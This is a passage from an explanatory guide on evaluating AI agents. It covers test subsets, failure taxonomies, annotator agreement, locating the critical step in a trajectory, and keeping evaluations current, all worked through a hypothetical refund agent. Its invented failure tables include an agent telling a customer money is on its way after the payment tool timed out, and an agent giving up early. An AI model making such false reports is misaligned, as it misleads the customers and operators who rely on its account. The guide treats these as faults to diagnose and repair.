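She and Lin used these estimates to choose questions in two ways. To make a fixed subset of 200 questions, they sorted all 519 by difficulty, divided the list into 200 groups of nearly equal size, and took the middle question from each. In adaptive testing, the software chooses each question based on the answers so far. A question that the agent will almost certainly pass reveals little, so the software picks one whose predicted chance of a pass is near 50%, updates its estimate of the agent's ability, and repeats. At the end, it uses the model to predict the results on the questions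 it skipped. A more elaborate version estimates several abilities for the agent, since it may be good at some kinds of question and bad at others.

The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions | About 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing old verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset spread over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
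| Adaptive testing, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate at every size, with an error of 1.03 points from 200 questions. But the team chose the fixed subsets for everyday use, because adaptive testing must wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while Meta's system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also gives every version the same questions, so engineers can see which ones changed from pass to fail. The subset of 200 remained accurate on five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points, and a subset based on a single day's 14 evaluations did about as well as one based on four weeks of them.

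The fixed subset has a modest advantage over random sampling. A random sample of 250 questions had an error of 1.46 points, so the subset saved roughly 50 questions. A company without a long record of evaluations loses little by sampling at random, as long as it uses the same sample for every version. Wang also doubts that item response theory works well when answers vary a lot between trials, because a few results are weak evidence of how hard a question is. Meta's team had enough past evaluations to average out much of that variation.

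The errors in the table also exclude some of the random variation between runs. She and Lin compared each subset's score with the score from a single full evaluation, and took the subset's results from that same evaluation. If the agent happened to do unusually well in that evaluation, both scores were too high and still agreed. With a within-task variance like the refund agent's, the score from a full pass of 519 questions would vary by about 1.8 points. A subset with an error of 1.03 points therefore approximates one full pass well, but it can't be more reliable than that pass. She and Lin did not test whether the subsets can be used to detect versions that have become worse, or whether using them in a release gate would lead to the same decisions.

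*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) addresses that question more directly by replaying published results for pairs of agents. A partial test counted as sufficient if it rarely contradicted the full benchmark about which agent was better, covered all the main groups of tasks, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in phone-style apps, 25% in τ-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. When many agents have nearly the same score, almost every task can affect their ranking. Huang also judges partial tests against the full benchmark's result, which may itself be wrong by chance.

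Hugging Face reports that agent benchmarks can be cut by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking, compared with 100 to 200 for some older tests of single answers. The shop should run all 50 of its tasks because it has too few to drop any.

The right subset also depends on its purpose. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing tasks without any past results. On five of the ten benchmarks, picking tasks in turn from different categories and lengths gave the best estimate of the full score. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47, compared with $225 for the full benchmark, and gave a score within 0.8 points of the full one. When a language model picked the tasks it rated hardest, 53.0% of them ended in failure, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. Those tasks would make the agent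 look far worse than it is, but an engineer who wants to study its failures gets nearly twice as many for the same money.

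## Building a failure taxonomy from the agent's own trajectories

Many teams evaluate their systems and still don't know what to change. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 described this problem. One participant's team measured whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents. When she asked what the developers would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". Another participant said a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it.

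The interviews point to two causes. Some results are vague. A tester found one chatbot patronising, and the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, persona, reply length or conversation flow. Other results are precise, but several parts of the system could be responsible. A wrong answer may come from the prompt, the model, the temperature, the search that supplies documents, or some combination of these.

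Van der Maden and colleagues held the interviews in early 2025, mostly with people whose products answer questions, summarise text or chat. An agent has more parts that can fail, so a score alone probably helps its developers even less, but its trajectories give them much more evidence about what went wrong.

A failure taxonomy is a defined list of failure types that a company uses to label failed trajectories. If each type covers failures that need the same repair, engineers can use the number of failures of each type to decide where to start.

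### Reading the refund agent's failures

In the invented example, the shop ran five full passes, for a total of 250 trials, and 60 failed the final-state check. Several failures may come from the same task, so the readers should begin with one or two from each task. Otherwise, one difficult task could dominate their notes.

The source of the failure records also affects which failures appear in the taxonomy. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines 397 failure records from published research with 1,196 failures from GitHub. It treats differences between the two sets as differences in what each source makes visible, not in how often agents fail in a particular way. If the shop read only complaints, it would learn about refunds that never arrived but little about refunds that were too generous.

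The shop can copy the procedure that *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) used on 170 failed trajectories. Readers went through each trajectory step by step and noted every failure, including those from which the agent later recovered. For each failure, they recorded the step number, a short description and why it counted as a failure. They started without a list of categories so that the categories would come from the trajectories. They then identified the critical step, which is the first failure from which the agent did not recover.

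The table shows how this might look for six of the shop's failures, all invented.

| What happened | Reader's note | Critical step |
|---|---|---|
| The order record shows a list price of $80 and a payment of $64. The agent refunds $80. | Refunded list price | The refund |
| The payment tool times out. The agent says the money is on its way and closes the ticket. | Promised money after a timeout | The message to the customer |
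| The policy search returns the current version and last year's, which allowed 60 days. The agent tells a customer on day 41 that she qualifies, then refunds her. | Used last year's policy | The message to the customer |
| An order arrived in two parcels. The agent counts the 30 days from the first parcel and refuses. | Counted from wrong parcel | The refusal |
| The agent cannot find the order by name and passes the case to an employee without asking for an email address. | Gave up too early | The hand-over, by convention |
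| The simulated customer accepts a replacement that her brief doesn't mention. | Customer left her brief | None, because the test is at fault |

In the third trial, the database first becomes incorrect when the agent issues the refund. An engineer who looked only at that step would examine the payment tool, which worked. The agent had already committed to the old policy one step earlier, so the reader records that earlier step. If the agent had noticed the date on the document and corrected itself before issuing the refund, the mistake would not have been critical.

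The fifth trial has no step at which success became impossible, because the agent could still have asked for the email address, so the reader marks the hand-over instead.

The readers should also review some successful trials, perhaps 20, to find out which mistakes usually don't stop the agent from succeeding. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates in which several models discuss a question before answering it. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, so counting them only in the failures would have overstated their importance. By contrast, the models persisted in a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

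Barke and colleagues report that reading a customer service trajectory took 20 minutes on average, with a median length of 36 steps, and that reading all 170 of their trajectories took 62.5 hours. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 27 hours to read the shop's 60 failures and 20 successes. The shop's conversations are shorter, which would reduce the time, but a second reader would double the total hours.

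### From notes to definitions

The readers next sort their notes into groups. In the first, third and fourth trials, the agent misread something a tool had returned, but the shop needs three types for these failures because their repairs differ. The order tool could return only the amount paid, someone could remove last year's policy from the search, and the order tool could calculate the last day for returns.

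*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for an airline agent. It splits the task of changing a booking into deciding whether the rules permit the change and making the change, because errors in each part need different solutions.

Each type needs a definition that a person who didn't take part in the sorting can apply. For the third trial it could read as follows:

- **Name:** expired policy applied.
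- **Include:** the agent's decision follows a version of the policy that was not in force on the date of the trial.
- **Exclude:** the agent followed the current version but counted the days wrongly (use "wrong deadline"), or the search returned only the old version (use "fault in the test").

A failure type's definition should depend only on what the trajectory shows. *RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, has a failure type for disturbing the scene. It covers both an agent that failed to foresee the consequences of a movement and one that hit an object by accident, because the data don't show which happened. For the same reason, the shop's taxonomy should not include a type called "carelessness".

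Barke and colleagues kept reading and merging notes until new trajectories produced no new kinds of failure. They then froze the definitions and used them to label the remaining trajectories and relabel the earlier ones. The shop should also keep an "other" type, with a written note for each case, so that nobody has to force a failure into a type that doesn't fit.

### Checking that two people use the list alike

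Two readers should now label the same trajectories without seeing each other's answers. For example, they might label 50 failures using only two types, "misread a tool result" and "something else".

| | Second reader: misread | Second reader: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: misread | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| First reader: something else | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The readers agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%, which looks good. But each of them chose "misread" 80% of the time. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "misread" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "something else" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

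κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is low because, as the table shows, at least one reader chose "something else" for 15 failures, but both chose it for only five. With 50 trajectories, kappa is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.72. For a longer list of failure types, chance agreement is the product of the two readers' shares for each type, summed over all types.

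A low kappa usually means that two definitions overlap or that one type is so broad that readers assign every unclear case to it. The readers should discuss the trajectories they labeled differently, revise the definitions and then label a new set.

Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 trajectories using a list of nine failure types, and the pairwise kappas were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90. The three had probably helped develop the list, so newcomers might agree less. Pitre and colleagues let readers give a trajectory several labels and measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both readers used divided by the number that either used. It was 0.82 for broad groups and 0.73 for detailed types.

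Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two employees who learned the same outdated policy could agree perfectly. The readers should also compare which steps they marked as critical, because they may choose the same failure type for different reasons.

### Counting failures by frequency and severity

Suppose 18 of the 60 failures are refunds of the list price and six come from the expired policy. List-price errors are three times as common, but if each one costs the shop $16 and each refund under the expired policy costs $64, the totals in the tests are $288 for list-price errors and $384 for expired-policy refunds. (These figures are invented.) Removing the expired policy document may then be worth more than correcting the more frequent error, and it is probably quicker.

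Some harm is harder to measure in money. Mazaheri and Mazaheri label the kind of mistake separately from its impact, which may be an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or nothing. The same mistake can have different effects. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order and closes it again, the harm is small, but if it reads out that customer's address, the shop has a privacy problem.

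The most common errors are not always the ones that make agents fail. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 trajectories of agents that research difficult questions on the web. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but trajectories that contained them failed less often than those with rarer errors, such as skipping a check or settling on an answer too early. Many errors occurred during searching, mainly because the agents spent so much time on it, but a given step was more likely to contain an error when the agents were making decisions or writing up their answers.

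As with the pass rate, only the tasks the shop drew at random from recent tickets can show how often each type affects customers.

### What the published taxonomies label

Two taxonomies from 2025 have shaped most later ones. MAST covers systems in which several agents work together and lists 14 types of failure, grouped into design faults, misunderstandings between agents and poor checking of results. TRAIL has 20 categories, which four software engineers applied to 117 trajectories from the GAIA benchmark. The table compares them with three newer taxonomies.

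| Taxonomy | What gets a label | Where the types came from | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | The whole trajectory, with one or more types | Hundreds of annotated trajectories | Multi-agent systems for coding, mathematics and general tasks |
| TRAIL | Each error within a trajectory | Its authors' own list | Mainly research questions |
| *Aegis* | The first failed part of the task that the agent did not put right | 142 failed trajectories | Airline and retail service, files, customer records, medical records |
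| *AGENTRX* | The critical step, with exactly one type | Readers' notes on three kinds of agent | Retail service, cloud incidents, web and file tasks, and others |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* | Every stretch of the trajectory that contributes to a wrong or unsupported answer | Models' explanations of errors, which people sorted into 18 faults | Web research |

Because of these differences, the counts from one taxonomy can't be compared with those from another. A research trajectory with four harmful errors would add four to the count in the last row but only one under *AGENTRX*. Wang, Feng and colleagues also found errors in 36.9% of successful trajectories, and Barke and colleagues' list would not cover those errors because it explains failures. Even lists that seem identical can differ. Mazaheri and Mazaheri state that they adopt the nine *AGENTRX* categories with small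 changes of wording, but their list includes looping and contaminated memory, which are not in Barke and colleagues' list.

Labelling more of each trajectory takes longer. Seven experts spent over 300 hours each on the research trajectories, or at least 45 minutes per trajectory, even though language models had first marked the likely errors. One label at the critical step is usually enough for a company deciding what to repair next.

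### Whether a model can find the critical step

If a language model could find the critical step, people would have much less to read. Researchers have tested whether models can do this many times in 2026. Several used Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated the systems used in 126 of the runs, and people designed those used in the other 58.

| Method | Failures | Exact step found |
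|---|---|---|
| *AGENTRX*, using GPT-5 | Retail service (τ-bench) | 43% |
| *AGENTRX*, using GPT-5 | Web and file tasks | 36% |
| *AGENTRX*, using GPT-5 | Cloud incidents | 83% |
| *FALAT* (2026) | Who&When, systems designed by people | 29% |
| Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights* | Who&When, systems designed by people | 22% to 34%, depending on the model |
| Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute* | Errors that researchers had inserted | 91% |
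| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | 27% |

The 83% for cloud incidents is less impressive than it looks, because those trajectories had a median of three steps. Length also partly explains the difference between 91% and 27%, since the trajectories with inserted errors had about six candidate steps each and those with natural failures had 27. Inserted errors are probably also easier to recognise. Duan and colleagues' method learns from labelled failures and compares little more than the words and word fragments in each step, and the inserted errors may well share telltale wording. The shop should therefore judge such a tool by its results on natural failures.

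Some of the wrong answers may come from disagreement over the labels. Barke and colleagues describe a run in Who&When whose marked step was not critical by their definition. The agent recovered from it by switching tools and failed only later, when it invented a file path. Bi and colleagues make the same criticism and expect the problem to grow, because more capable agents fix more of their early mistakes.

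A failed customer service run may also have no step that made success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran agents on τ-bench and looked for the critical step in each failure, meaning the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the researchers labelled the point where it stopped. On their data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. For failures with a confirmed critical step, it was hardly better than chance.

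The agents in this study succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so a current agent may give up less often. Still, any company that buys a diagnostic tool should compare it with the last-step rule on its own agent's failures. The tools that Naagarajan and Streif tested did no better than the rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published methods clearly beat it on other data.

The shop can also use their replay method. After each change the agent makes to the database, the harness copies the database and tries to complete the reference solution from there. If the agent refunds $80 when the reference solution calls for a single refund of $64, the solution can no longer be completed, so the harness marks that refund as the step that made success impossible. This needs no language model, but it finds only the step that did the damage, not the earlier misunderstanding. For the customer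 who qualified only under last year's policy, it would mark the refund, and a reader would still have to find the misunderstanding in the message before it.

Models have trouble naming the type of failure too. *DeFA* (2026) named the right type in 34% to 41% of the runs with inserted errors, depending on the model. For *AGENTRX* the figure was 46% to 66%, depending on the domain. The most common type among its 39 retail failures, with 13 cases, was a user request that lacked necessary information. Two versions of the method, each run three times, labelled none of these cases correctly, so a company that relied on the model's counts would have missed its most common type of failure.

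Most of these results come from models that are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. For now, a model is more useful for suggesting where to look than for producing the final counts. It could propose two or three steps with a reason for each, and an employee could confirm one or reject them all. *AGENTRX* cost $0.18 per trajectory in its cheaper mode and a plain LLM judge cost $0.05, so suggestions for the shop's 60 failures would cost about $3 to $11. The shop should test the model's labels against its readers' labels, as it would with any LLM judge.

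### Whether a general list is enough

A company could save the reading by adopting a published list. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, make the best case that agents in different fields fail in similar ways. They collected more than 60 named error categories from 27 papers on 19 benchmarks and sorted them into six clusters:

- wrong tool calls
- plans that break constraints
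- decline over long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- unsafe actions
- unreliable measurement

They point out that several research teams had arrived at overlapping categories on their own.

This only partly supports a general upper level. Anyone who keeps merging 60 categories will end up with a few broad ones, and according to the review, another team might have drawn the boundaries differently. Some clusters also don't apply to every agent. The refund agent works alone, so it can't have coordination failures, and the last cluster describes faults in tests rather than in agents.

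General lists of failure types seem to cover most failures in new domains. Barke and colleagues developed their nine types on three kinds of agent, froze the list and then applied it to 45 trajectories from nine other task domains, and nearly all of them fitted. But two types, failing to follow instructions and misreading a tool's output, each accounted for a third of the failures, so a list can cover a new domain and still be little help in deciding what to repair there.

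MAST transferred less completely, because four of the nine *AGENTRX* types, including invalid tool calls and system failures, have no equivalent in it. When Barke and colleagues ran their tool on the 1,022 MAST trajectories, 7.6% received one of these four labels. That share is small, but a taxonomy for a customer service agent that depends on a payment system still needs a type for system failures.

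Some of the strongest evidence for specific lists comes from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, by Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), who also developed MAST. They had language models write a separate list of failure types for each of six domains. The average Jaccard index between two lists was 0.14, so two lists of 20 types would have about five in common. Mapping the types onto broader families raised the average to 0.50. Some of the difference between the detailed lists may be only in wording, but the domains evidently share broad kinds of failure more than detailed ones.

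Cemri and colleagues also tested a tailored list of failure types on TRAIL's research trajectories. A panel of four models labelled the trajectories once with TRAIL's 20 categories and once with a list that models had derived from the trajectories. The panel agreed more with the human experts about the general area of each failure when it used the derived list (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for TRAIL's categories).

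It is less clear whether tailored lists improve agents. In one experiment, a coding agent paused to check its work against a list of failures. It solved 25 of 50 problems without these pauses, 30 when it wrote a free critique of its work, 34 with MAST's general list and 35 with a list made for that agent. A difference of one problem is no evidence that the tailored list is better, and with only 50 problems, even the gap between the free critique and MAST's list could be chance. With another scaffold and 150 trials per list, the agent succeeded in 70.7% of trials with the tailored list and 67.3% with MAST's, a difference that could also be chance. These results don't show whether human engineers, who can reread the trajectories, would gain more from specific failure types than an agent does.

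General types can lead to repairs if each one points to a part of the system. *Aegis* is the clearest example, with six types that include failing to find information, miscalculating with a tool's output, breaking a business rule and running out of steps. Song and colleagues matched five of the six to a change in the agent's environment, such as moving calculations and rule checks from the model into the tools. They found no such change for the sixth, in which agents ignored what the user had asked for. The changes raised average success by 6.7% to 12.5% on tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the list, with no change to the agents or their models. They also cut model costs by 7.1% to 17.7%.

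Even there, the general type was only a starting point. "Breaks a rule of the business" suggests that a tool should check the rule, but someone has to read the trajectories to learn which rule the agent breaks. For the shop, that type would combine refunds under an expired policy with refunds that skip the identity check. The shop would stop the first by removing the expired policy document and the second by making the payment tool refuse unverified refunds. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a type called "domain knowledge gap", for mistakes that an expert in the field would have avoided. A shop that found ten of these would still have to read the trajectories to learn what knowledge its agent lacked.

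### A list with two levels

The shop can combine both approaches by grouping its own failure types under a few general ones. Here is how it might group its 60 hypothetical failures.

| General type | The shop's own type | Failures | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a tool's result | Refunds the list price | 18 | Have the order tool return only the amount paid |
| Misreads a tool's result | Refunds the wrong customer's order | 2 | Make the payment tool check that the order belongs to the customer |
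| Misapplies a rule | Counts the days from the wrong date | 13 | Have the order tool calculate the deadline |
| Misapplies a rule | Applies an expired policy | 6 | Remove old versions from the search |
| Reports something false | Promises money that the payment tool has not confirmed | 8 | Have the scaffold check the payment before the message goes out |
| Stops too early | Passes on a case it could have solved | 7 | State in the prompt what to try first |
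| Fault in the test | Simulated customer departs from her brief | 4 | Correct the brief and rerun the trial |
| Other | None yet | 2 | Read again when more cases appear |

The general types let the shop compare this agent with others it may build later, and they are easier to apply consistently. Pitre and colleagues had people describe failures in their own words before seeing any list. Of the errors they noticed, 98.1% fitted one of the six broad groups and 93.4% fitted a detailed type. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single general list to label failures on different benchmarks, which would be almost impossible with types as specific as the shop's.

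Engineers will mostly work from the specific types. They should make one repair at a time and rerun the affected tasks after each, as van der Maden and colleagues recommend, because otherwise they won't know which change helped. Each repair also tests the taxonomy. If the agent still refunds the list price after engineers change the order tool to return only the amount paid, the readers probably misunderstood the cause and need to reread those trajectories.

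The shop shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small counts. If failures under the expired policy fell from six to three in the next version, the drop could easily be luck. When a failure type is equally common in two versions and occurs nine times in total, the second version will have three or fewer of those failures about 25% of the time.

### How a list goes out of date

A taxonomy describes the failures of a particular agent, and a new model or scaffold can make parts of it obsolete. Zhu and colleagues moved GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, from a benchmark's original scaffold, which required actions as text in a fixed format, to one with structured tool calls. Its score on database tasks rose by 26.6 points, apparently because most of its formatting errors disappeared. A taxonomy based on the original scaffold would have included formatting errors, which hardly occurred in the new one.

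Cemri and colleagues followed such changes through a long automatic redesign of an agent for olympiad problems. By the 92nd round, 12 of the 28 failure types from midway through the process no longer occurred. As the agent gained new parts, failures linked to the roles of those parts grew from 39.8% to 46.9% of the total, while failures linked to subject knowledge fell from 32.0% to 25.5%. To keep the list current, a program periodically applied it to recent trajectories and proposed types to merge, add or rename.

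A new type of failure is harder to notice than the disappearance of an old one. If readers or an LLM judge must choose from last year's list, they will put a new failure under the nearest old type, and the counts will look normal. After a change of model, the shop should repeat the first stage on a sample and write free notes before anyone looks at the list. If a new type makes up 5% of failures, a random sample of 50 failures has a 92% chance of including at least one case.

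A much better agent makes this check harder because it produces fewer failures to read. If the new version fails only 5% of the shop's 250 trials, the shop will have about 12 failures, and its chance of seeing a type that makes up 5% of failures falls to 46%. To get more failures, the shop can collect them over several evaluations, add harder tasks or include failures from live use.

When the shop changes a definition, it should give the list a new version number and relabel some of the old agent's trajectories using the new list. Suppose the new list moves refunds for split parcels from "counts the days from the wrong date" to a type of their own. The count for the old type would drop even if the agent still made the same mistakes. Types that no longer occur should stay on the list, marked as inactive, because they may return with a later model and the shop can build regression tests from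 their trajectories.

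## Keeping the evaluation current and choosing what to build or buy

Tasks, graders and test environments go out of date just as failure types do. A year after launch, the shop may have a new model, a new returns policy and different customers, while its 50 tasks still reflect the old business. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* calls the result "evaluation debt". The average score improves, yet customers report that the agent has got worse. The team can't reproduce the problem because the live agent's memory, tool timeout and system prompt differ from those of the tested agent. Someone then adds a few tasks, and the average recovers only because the measurement has changed.

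### Why an evaluation decays

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The grader rejects good work, or failures fit no known type | Read the new model's trajectories before trusting its score |
| Changed tools or policy | The test copies differ from the live systems | Compare the two automatically and update the affected tasks |
| Shifting users | A common kind of request has no task | Draw new tasks from recent tickets |
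| Tasks that every version passes | The score is near 100% and hardly moves | Use these tasks only as regression tests, and write harder ones |
| Agent tuned to the test | The score rises on familiar tasks but not on unseen ones | Keep some tasks hidden from the engineers |

A change of policy is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose the shop extends its deadline for faulty goods from 30 days to 45. In the refusal task, the customer reports the fault 41 days after delivery, so the agent should now refund her. But the test environment still has a copy of the old policy, so the agent reads that and refuses, and the grader passes the trial. The reference solution still works too. The shop therefore needs a program that compares the copied policy with the live one every night. Each task should also list the rules it depends on, so that whoever changes a rule can find the tasks to correct.

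Cursor refreshes its in-house benchmark, CursorBench, every few months to keep up with its users. By the third version, the problems involved roughly twice as many files and lines of code as in the first. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that the company traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives each task a real request and a known solution. The shop could similarly make tasks from tickets in which an employee corrected the agent.

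According to Cursor's published changelog, version 3.0 of its evaluation set covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Later versions added planning, code review, instruction following and then long jobs, and version 4.1 raised the time limit. The best model scored 65.4% on 1 December 2026, so there is still room to measure improvements. A company has to rerun an older version of its agent on each new set, as it does after repairing a single task.

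Tasks that every version passes make improvements look smaller. If every version passes 20 of the shop's 50 tasks, a gain of 10 points on the other 30 raises the overall score by only 6. The 20 easy tasks also use 40% of the trials without making the comparison more precise. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first. Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at each piece of code and did not show the gains on longer, more complex work, so the company built a new evaluation for agents.

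### Tests of new ability and regression tests

Anthropic recommends separate sets of tasks for capability tests and regression tests. Capability tests measure what the agent can learn to do, so they should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests check that it can still do what it did before, so nearly every trial should pass. Once the agent handles a capability task reliably, the task moves to the regression set. Descript, which makes a video editing agent, regularly runs one set of each kind.

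The shop might write capability tasks for exchanges and split payments before its agent can handle either. When a new model comes out, these tasks show within a day whether the agent is ready for that work.

A regression suite needs its own rule for when to hold a release. Suppose it has 40 tasks, each with a 99% chance of success. If the shop runs each task once, at least one will fail in a third of suite runs, even if the agent hasn't changed. A single trial would also catch a task whose success rate has fallen to 50% only half the time. The shop could instead run each task three times, add four more trials for any task with a failure, and hold the release if any of those four fail. This rule would hold back an equally good version about 5% of the time and catch a drop to 50% on one task 82% of the time.

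Neither set shows whether the engineers have tuned the agent to the test. The engineers read the failed trajectories, add a sentence to the prompt for each fault, and run the same tasks again. The score goes up, but some of those sentences may help only with the particular jackets and vouchers in those tasks. To measure this, the shop can hold back some tasks and keep both the tasks and their trajectories from the engineers. Someone else runs them before major releases and reports only the total score.

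Suppose that over six months the agent gains 16 points on the 50 familiar tasks and 4 points on 25 held-back ones (invented figures). With five trials per task, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 12-point gap is suspicious but could still be chance. A held-back set this small can reveal only severe tuning to the familiar tasks. Each time the team chooses a version by its held-back score, it also tunes the agent slightly to the held-back tasks, so the shop should move some of them into the familiar set every few months and write replacements.

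*Hidden Technical Debt* also suggests rerunning existing tasks under changed conditions, for example with a lower limit on turns or an added outdated document. If the agent has learned only one way to complete a task, its score will fall sharply.

### From a production failure to a regression test

The best source of new tasks is the live agent's failures. Suppose a customer has bought two jackets for $64 each, and the zip on one breaks. In the evening, the agent refunds $64. The next morning, she asks in the same chat whether the money is on its way. To save money, the scaffold deletes the earlier part of any chat that has been idle for more than an hour, and the order tool doesn't show refunds. The agent therefore concludes that she is still owed $64 and refunds her again. The payment service accepts the second refund because she paid $128 in total. She doesn't complain, but an employee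 notices the case on a daily list of orders with more than one refund.

The employee starts with triage, confirming that the second refund was a mistake and finding three more cases among the month's 2,000 chats. Engineers limit the damage the same day by making the payment tool ask for approval before any second refund on an order. They then look for the cause by restoring the saved state from just before the morning message and continuing from there with either the shortened chat or the full one, a method that *Hidden Technical Debt* calls branching. The agent tries to refund the customer again in seven of ten trials with the shortened chat but never with the full chat, so the fault lies in the scaffold's deletion rule.

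Next, someone anonymises the case by replacing the names, addresses and order numbers. They shift all dates by the same number of days, which preserves the deadlines and the overnight gap. They also rewrite the customer's messages, since an unusual phrase or story can identify a person. The engineers then run the faulty version on the anonymised case. If it no longer fails, the changes removed a detail that the failure depended on.

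The engineers then turn the case into a task. Every simulated customer so far has replied at once, so they add a feature to the harness that moves its clock forward eleven hours between the two messages. They also write the opposite task, in which a second refund is due because the customer reports the next morning that the second zip has broken too.

The grader for the first task can't rely on the final state alone, because the payment tool now blocks the second refund and the database would look right even if the agent had tried to pay twice. The grader also fails any trial in which the agent requests a second refund. It must pass the reference solution and fail two wrong solutions, one that requests a second refund and one that never answers the question.

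After the engineers change the scaffold to keep a record of refunds, the agent passes all ten trials. The faulty version passed only three, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But ten passes are only enough to conclude that the failure rate is probably below 26%. The engineers add the task to the regression suite, where each release adds more trials. They also add a variant with different goods and wording to the held-back set, because they now know the original case too well.

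### What tests, monitoring and customers each reveal

The shop's 50 tasks could not have revealed the double refund because none included an overnight gap. Other sources of evidence miss different failures.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | A lower success rate, before any customer meets the new version | Situations for which nobody wrote a task |
| Production monitoring | Double refunds, slow tools, new kinds of request | Whether a refusal was right, because live tickets have no answer key |
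| A/B tests | Whether the new version changes what customers do, such as how often they complain | Small effects, and the reasons for any effect |
| User reports | Problems nobody expected, with real examples | Mistakes that customers don't notice or that benefit them |

A/B tests need many customers to detect small effects. Suppose 5% of the shop's chats end in a complaint. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 chats with each version, or two weeks at 2,000 chats a month. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 8,100 with each version, or eight months. A/B tests are therefore useful to the shop only for detecting large effects. A company with as many users as Cursor can learn more from them. According to Jain, Cursor's live experiments catch changes that score well with an offline grader but make the agent worse to work with. When Cursor removed one search tool in such an experiment,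 it found that the tool mattered most for questions about large code collections.

Even a company with extensive tests can depend on its users to find a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made its coding agent worse that spring:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. Users did not, and it reversed the change a month later.
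- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product, and took over a week to find.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

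Each fault calls for a different remedy. In the first case, the tests had measured the loss but not how much users would mind. The second fault needed a test with an idle session, and the third needed a wider set of tests. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked at first like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions. It also releases risky changes gradually and wants more of its staff to use the public version of the product.

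### Releasing changes without a person's approval

These blind spots also affect whether a company should release changes based on automated tests alone. VentureBeat asked its readers about this three times in 2026. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already allowed some such releases or were building towards them within a year. By August the figure was 56%, according to Plumb. That included 32% who already allowed them, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were building towards them.

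The fall is weak evidence that companies have become more cautious. The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. About 118 of the 140 August respondents came from organisations with such agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 9 points, before accounting for any bias in who responded. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases, although the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month, which suggests that the samples differed in other ways too. In the June survey of 157 enterprises, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), about two-thirds allowed or were preparing for such releases, but only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

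The shop can decide case by case how to release a change. It could release a clearer greeting once the tests pass, because a bad greeting does little harm and is easy to undo. A change that affects who gets money should also have a person's approval and a trial period with a small share of customers.

### What a company can get ready-made

Much of the infrastructure for running an evaluation is the same for every company, and free software provides most of that shared part. The rest depends on how the company works.

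| Part of the evaluation | Available ready-made | What the shop must supply |
|---|---|---|
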